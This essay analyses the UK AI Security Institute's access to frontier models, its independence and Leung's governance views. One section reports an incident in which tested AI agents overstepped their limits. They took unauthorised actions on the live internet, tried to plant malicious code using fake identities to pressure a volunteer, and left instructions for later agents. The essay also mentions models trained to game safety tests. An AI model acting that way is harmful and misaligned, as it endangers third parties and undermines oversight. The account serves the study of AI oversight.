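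The White House then reversed its position, and on 11 October the Telegraph reported that developers could again share models with the institute before release. Reuters repeated the story in The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026). Cavanaugh and Camilleri put the interruption at 17 days, which is the time between the two newspaper reports. It was probably longer for Anthropic, which had by then withheld Mythos 5.1 for 40 days. The reversal allowed companies to share models but did not require them to. OpenAI evidently shared one, since the institute tested GPT-6.2 Astra in November.

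### Goodwill or a legal power

The episode strengthened an old objection, that the institute's access depends on the goodwill of the companies it tests. Cavanaugh and Camilleri argued in Tech Policy Press that the institute could no longer take privileged access for granted, and that only legislation would change its position. But they recommended that the institute depend less on early access, help build a British AI testing industry, and do more research on subjects such as verification. *The UK's AI Security Institute* (Taylor, 2026), published in The House, a magazine about Parliament, described the institute as "treading a delicate path" as calls for regulation grew.

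In *Guardrails for growth*, published on 18 November 2026, Parliament's Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee praised the institute's work but warned that voluntary cooperation did not guarantee access to new models before release. The committee listed the lack of statutory powers for model access among ten gaps in the UK's arrangements. It rightly treated the lack of a power to restrict or halt deployment as a separate gap, since a law on access alone would not provide that power.

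Defenders of the voluntary approach can reply that it has given the institute access sooner than a law would have. The institute had tested its first unreleased model by the spring of 2024. The EU's AI Act lets the European Commission demand access to general-purpose models, but under the Act's timetable the Commission could not begin enforcing those rules until August 2026. Companies may also be more open with a body that cannot punish them, because a developer that expects a regulator to use its test results in court has good reason to hand over only what the law requires.

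The record supports the reply for the institute's first years, when it had little expertise and nobody knew what a useful law would require. The reply is less convincing now that the institute has shown it can do the tests and the companies' models have become far more dangerous in the hands of hackers. A legal duty would also protect a cooperative company from competitors that skip testing to release sooner.

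British law would not easily have solved the problem of September 2026. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee acknowledged that most of the leading models come from American and Chinese firms, which are outside the UK's jurisdiction. Parliament could make testing a condition of selling a model in Britain, which would give companies a strong incentive to comply. But Anthropic was not offering Mythos 5.1 to British customers, so that condition would have given the institute no leverage over the company. A broader duty could have forced Anthropic to choose between a British legal demand and a White House request. A legal power would work best when a company was itself reluctant to allow testing, and it would still need the support of an agreement with Washington.

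In November 2024 Kyle said the government would make the companies' voluntary agreements legally binding the following year, but it did not. In October 2026, as the White House reversed its ban, the UK government was preparing to push for tougher security measures and international regulation, according to Butcher (2026), in *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban*. The AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, promised greater safeguards in a speech on 12 October. Woollacott (2026), in *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards in the face of advanced AI*, questioned whether his pledges went far enough.

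The Labour MP Alex Sobel has proposed a more drastic bill, drafted by the campaign group ControlAI. According to Business Matters, it would outlaw building superintelligent AI in the UK and oblige ministers to track and limit technologies that might lead to it. Private member's bills like this one seldom become law without government support, and it mainly aims to prohibit superintelligence rather than give testers access to models. The committee's report is the more direct route to a legal power over access. Governments normally have two months to answer a select committee, so the reply would be due in January 2027. In early December 2026 the power was still only a proposal.

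## Her case for public assessment of frontier models

In 2018 Leung argued that AI companies should lead in governing AI because governments were poorly equipped to do it. In 2024, as chief technology officer of the UK government's AI Safety Institute, she argued that a public body should make the decisions.

### Her early case for the companies

Leung set out the earlier view in a talk to effective altruists, members of a movement concerned with how to do the most good. The transcript appeared the next year as *Why Companies Should be Leading on AI Governance* (Leung, 2019). She used "governance" broadly to mean the norms, processes and institutions that help solve a shared problem on a global scale. By that definition, a company that sets a technical standard or discloses its risks is already doing some governing.

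She thought states had two main weaknesses. Their laws treated technology as static, while AI changes quickly. They also lacked the in-house expertise to see where AI was heading, so she expected them either to restrict it early out of fear or to act too late. The companies had the experts and the latest information, and they were used to working across borders.

Leung argued that the profit motive could lead companies to behave well, because they wanted to avoid clumsy regulation and keep their customers and staff. Her best example was companies that make DNA to order. They voluntarily began screening their customers for malicious intent, and the US government made this its policy a couple of years later.

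This argument depends on the public noticing bad behaviour and on the company caring about its reputation. Leung admitted that some companies do not care and get away with it. When someone objected that AI companies are not democratic, she replied that one could give up some democracy in exchange for speed and better-designed rules. But she could not say what people could do if a company went wrong. She also said that companies could not govern AI alone and that the system should be "publicly accountable".

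In her July 2019 doctoral thesis, *Who will govern artificial intelligence?*, Leung modelled the politics of AI as a relationship between the state, firms and researchers, each with its own goals, resources and constraints. The model follows a technology through a life cycle, which suggests she did not expect the balance between the three to stay fixed. In an interview with the Future of Life Institute while she was at GovAI, she worried that people in her field spent too much time on a few AI companies, partly because companies seemed more familiar and less messy than governments. She added that she was not sure what to recommend instead.

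### The two papers of 2023

By 2023 Leung was at OpenAI and had co-written, with 20 others, a paper that was more sceptical of companies. *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues, 2023) proposed testing models both for dangerous abilities and for a tendency to use them harmfully. Leung had helped to organise a workshop on such tests that February. The paper recommended that developers test their own models, give outside researchers access and submit to independent audits. It also suggested that governments make the audits compulsory for highly capable models and that rules guarantee outsiders a minimum time for testing.

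Two months later, *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart et al., 2023) argued that self-regulation was unlikely to be enough. It called for safety standards, ways for regulators to see what developers were doing, and a means of enforcing the standards. It suggested that developers might need a licence to deploy, or even develop, the riskiest models. It also warned that governments could do damage by acting too soon. Leung was one of three authors credited with writing, research and setting the paper's direction, although the paper notes that not every author endorsed every claim.

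Shevlane and colleagues wanted a range of independent auditors. Anderljung and colleagues thought regulators could audit companies directly or through third parties, and did not choose an agency. Neither paper proposed a state laboratory like the institute. Leung's published case for a government body that does the testing itself dates from her time in office.

### What she said in office

In September 2024 she told Perrigo that "you really want a public interest body that is genuinely representing people" to make decisions about how AI is governed. She said these decisions "by definition" belonged outside the companies developing the models. She also said the institute was the best single place for developers to have a model evaluated for a range of frontier risks.

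Her later comments were less specific. In December 2025 the institute published the *Frontier AI Trends Report*, its first public analysis of two years of tests. Leung said the findings showed the importance of "independent evaluation to keep pace" with AI, Computer Weekly reported. In May 2026 she told The New York Times, in an article that The Star carried, that what kept her up at night was "the relative speed of the technology compared to the institutions like governments".

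She also spoke at a policy meeting in Sydney on 7 May 2025, held under the Chatham House Rule, so participants can repeat what she said but not attribute it to her. The United States Studies Centre, which hosted the meeting, noted a gap between what AI companies and governments know about the companies' systems. This is not evidence of Leung's own view, though she may well agree.

### Whether she changed her mind

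Leung does not appear to have explained publicly how the 2018 talk fits with her later remarks, but they can be partly reconciled by inference. In 2018 she was talking about the early stages of AI governance and expected others to follow the companies' lead. Her worry in 2026 about slow governments repeats one of her main points from 2018. Someone who thinks governments lack expertise could also reasonably work for one to help it acquire that expertise.

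But she probably did change her mind about who should decide. In 2018 she was willing to trade some democratic control for the companies' speed and knowledge. In 2024 she wanted the decision made by a body that represented the public, which by definition excluded the developers. The 2023 papers suggest that the change began before she joined the government, since both called for outside checks while she worked for a developer. The papers are also better evidence of her views than the interviews, because an official can be expected to speak well of her own institution.

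Her later position amounts to an argument with four premises, though she has not set it out in this form:

1. Developers should not be the only judges of their own models.
2. A government can gain the expertise to judge them.
3. It can keep pace with the technology.
4. Its findings can change what companies do.

### Developers as judges of their own models

A developer has a reason to be lenient with its own model, because a bad result can delay the product and help a competitor. It may also train a model to do well on safety tests without making it safer. Shevlane and colleagues compared this to the Volkswagen emissions scandal. The best evidence that developers' own checks are not enough is that the institute has found major gaps in the safeguards of every leading model it has tested, even though the developers have their own safety teams.

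Outsiders also struggle to check what companies tell them. On 30 November 2026 Liam Byrne, chair of the Commons business committee, told the Prime Minister that Anthropic had redacted much of an evaluator's published evidence about how the company uses AI to keep AI safe (Byrne, 2026, *Today’s AI debate with Andy Burnham*). Redactions can have good reasons, such as security, but readers cannot tell whether those reasons apply. Byrne's committee had already listed the lack of independent verification of safety claims as a gap in British policy.

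The main objection is that developers understand their models best. Shevlane and colleagues accepted this and wrote that there was no substitute for a company's own tests. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) write in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* that outside testers often have too little access, information and time, so they may miss dangerous abilities. In the survey *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (2024), multiple experts doubted that evaluation firms knew enough about subjects such as biological weapons, and some feared that the firms' tests would become "rubber stamps". These are good reasons to keep the companies' own tests and give outsiders better access, but they do not justify leaving the companies as the only judges.

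It is harder to show that the outside judge should be a government. Leung argued that a public body represents people, which no company or private auditor does. But the British government also wants AI companies to invest in the country, and Leung's own work covered both assessment and investment. When she stepped down, the AI minister credited her in the Cabinet Office's announcement with building the institute and establishing AI Growth Zones, the government's scheme to attract data centres. A government seeking investment from a company is still more accountable to the public than the company is, but it is not a neutral judge because it has a reason not to embarrass the company.

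### Expertise and independence

In 2018, one of Leung's main objections to state leadership was that governments lacked expertise. The institute's recruitment since 2023 is good evidence that a government can overcome this problem. Cavanaugh and Camilleri judged the institute "highly effective" and noted that ten other countries had set up similar bodies.

However, the institute gained much of its expertise by hiring from the companies it tests. Leung came from OpenAI and Irving from Google DeepMind. Hogarth was an early investor in Anthropic and gave up a large gain by selling his stake after he joined. The company was worth about $4 billion at the beginning of 2023 and was heading for a valuation of $900 billion by May 2026. The institute also has a research agreement with Google DeepMind.

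People also move from government to industry. Matt Clifford, Leung's predecessor as the Prime Minister's AI adviser, took a global lobbying job with Anthropic in 2026 while remaining chair of ARIA, a public research funder. Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Commons science committee, called this "a clear conflict of interest" in the House of Commons letter *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026). Her complaint did not concern the institute, but its staff could face a similar problem, since a researcher who plans to return to industry after a few years may be testing a future employer's model.

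The government could hardly avoid these ties, because most people who have built frontier models have worked for the companies that make them. There is no public evidence that the ties have softened the institute's findings, and it has published unflattering results about models from Anthropic and OpenAI. But it keeps much of its research private, so outsiders would struggle to find such evidence if it existed. Selling shares, as Hogarth did, removes one conflict of interest, but staff may still hope for a future job at a company they assess.

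Private firms could do some of the testing instead of government. Cavanaugh and Camilleri proposed that the institute help set requirements for these firms and that the UK's national accreditation body certify those that meet them. This would spread expertise more widely, but firms that depend on AI companies for work would have their own conflicts of interest.

### The incident of July 2026

In July 2026, AI agents in one of the institute's own tests acted against real people and organisations, which called the institute's competence into question. These agents are models that use software tools to work through a task over many steps. The institute disclosed the incident on 4 August, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *UK AI Tests Trigger Real-World Cyber Actions*.

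The AI Security Institute was comparing two simulated computer networks by having seven models attack them in 122 runs. According to its *Incident Report* (2026), agents went beyond the test in ten of these runs and took 19 unauthorised actions on the live internet. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of the actions, in nine of its 43 runs, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run. One agent took most of the 19 actions in a single sustained effort, however, so Mythos 5's rate of about one run in five is a poor guide to how often it would do the same elsewhere.

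In the most serious case, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a public software project and used fake identities to press a volunteer to accept it, but the volunteer refused. The agent also sent messages to other people and left instructions online that agents in later runs found and used. The institute found no evidence of real-world harm, but acknowledged that in several cases harm was narrowly avoided and that avoiding it depended on people being careful.

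The institute had deliberately given the agents internet access so that they could download tools; they had not escaped from its closed test environment. It had also switched off the developers' safeguards against hacking. In some runs the prompt wrongly implied that the task had no solution within the rules, but agents also went too far in runs with correct instructions. The institute had not told them to leave outsiders alone, because it had not thought that necessary with models trained to behave well.

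On 28 July the institute's general security monitoring flagged unusual data leaving a test system, and staff stopped all the runs within an hour. The institute had no monitoring designed to watch the test live. It had judged open internet access an acceptable risk with older models, and admitted that it did not reconsider this quickly enough as models improved. Shevlane and colleagues, including Leung, had warned in 2023 that testing could expose outsiders to harm and that testers needed safety protocols. No public account identifies who approved the internet access.

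The institute notified GitHub, which hosted the software project, and other affected parties, and helped remove what the agents had left behind. It promised to tighten control of internet access, add live monitoring that could block an agent's actions, and check that each task had a proper solution. It also began auditing its past tests and planned an independent review by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models.

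The incident shows that the institute's controls had fallen behind the models, but not that companies would do the job more safely. That same month, OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during one of the company's own tests. The institute found its own problem, stopped it quickly and published a fairly self-critical account. Testers need outside scrutiny too, especially when developers let them switch off safeguards.

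### Keeping pace

The institute can move much faster than the legislation Leung criticised in 2018, because researchers can change a test without waiting for Parliament. It published its findings on Claude Mythos Preview six days after Anthropic announced the model. Money is also less of a constraint than it was. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) says the Budget provided another £500 million for testing frontier AI and for cyber defences, but does not say how much would go to the institute.

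But Leung's remark in May 2026 suggests she thought governments were still too slow. The July incident supports her view, as does the success of OpenAI's models against Zero Energy, the institute's hardest simulated network. Faster testing would not fully solve the problem, because companies now use their models to help build the next ones, and a model may have serious effects inside a company before any pre-release test. Shevlane and colleagues suggested in 2023 that even internal use might require an evaluation, but Britain still has no such rule.

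The institute gave the Prime Minister a similar warning in a letter dated 29 November 2026. Leung had left the technology post two months earlier and was now vice-chair, but the letter is not a statement of her views. De Zoete and Burnikell, who signed it, wrote that AI's abilities could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control them, though they were "highly uncertain" about this. They added that current safety techniques had "significant limitations" and that no reliable evidence showed they would be adequate for much more capable systems, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026).

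In May, Leung worried that governments could not keep up with the technology. The letter implies a more serious problem, that even the developers may not be able to control it. Better tests would help reveal that danger but would not supply the missing safety techniques.

### Changing what companies do

The institute tells companies about the flaws it finds, and at least some act on them. Xander Davies, who leads its red team, told The New York Times that developers try to fix the problems and report back. Safeguards have also become stronger. According to UKTN's *AI safeguards improving but still vulnerable report finds* (2025), the time the institute needed to find a universal jailbreak, a general method of getting round a model's safety rules, rose about 40-fold, from minutes to several hours.

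That improvement is weaker evidence of the institute's influence than it looks, because companies have their own reasons to strengthen safeguards and every system the institute tested was still vulnerable. To show that its work caused the improvement, the institute would have to publish what it found, what the company changed and whether the fix lasted. Much of this remains private, and the institute shares some of its research only with certain companies and government agencies.

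Some secrecy is necessary because, as Shevlane and colleagues pointed out, publishing dangerous results could encourage new weapons programmes, and testing methods could help attackers. These are good reasons to withhold methods and detailed results, but much weaker reasons to withhold how many serious flaws a named model had or whether its developer fixed them before release. If the institute claims the right to judge models because it represents the public, the public needs enough information to evaluate its work.

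In 2024 Leung also said she wanted a public interest body to make the decisions, but the institute can only advise. The 2023 papers addressed this more directly by proposing compulsory audits and possibly licences. Leung did not call for such powers in any of her quoted remarks in office, though an official could hardly have done so before ministers agreed.

Burnham has since moved closer to the papers' position. On 30 November 2026 he proposed four international principles for AI, including that independent experts should be able to check whether developers are managing the risks. He suggested that these experts might work inside the companies. That would let them see models earlier and learn more about how developers use them internally, but it would also make it harder to stay independent of the companies they were judging.
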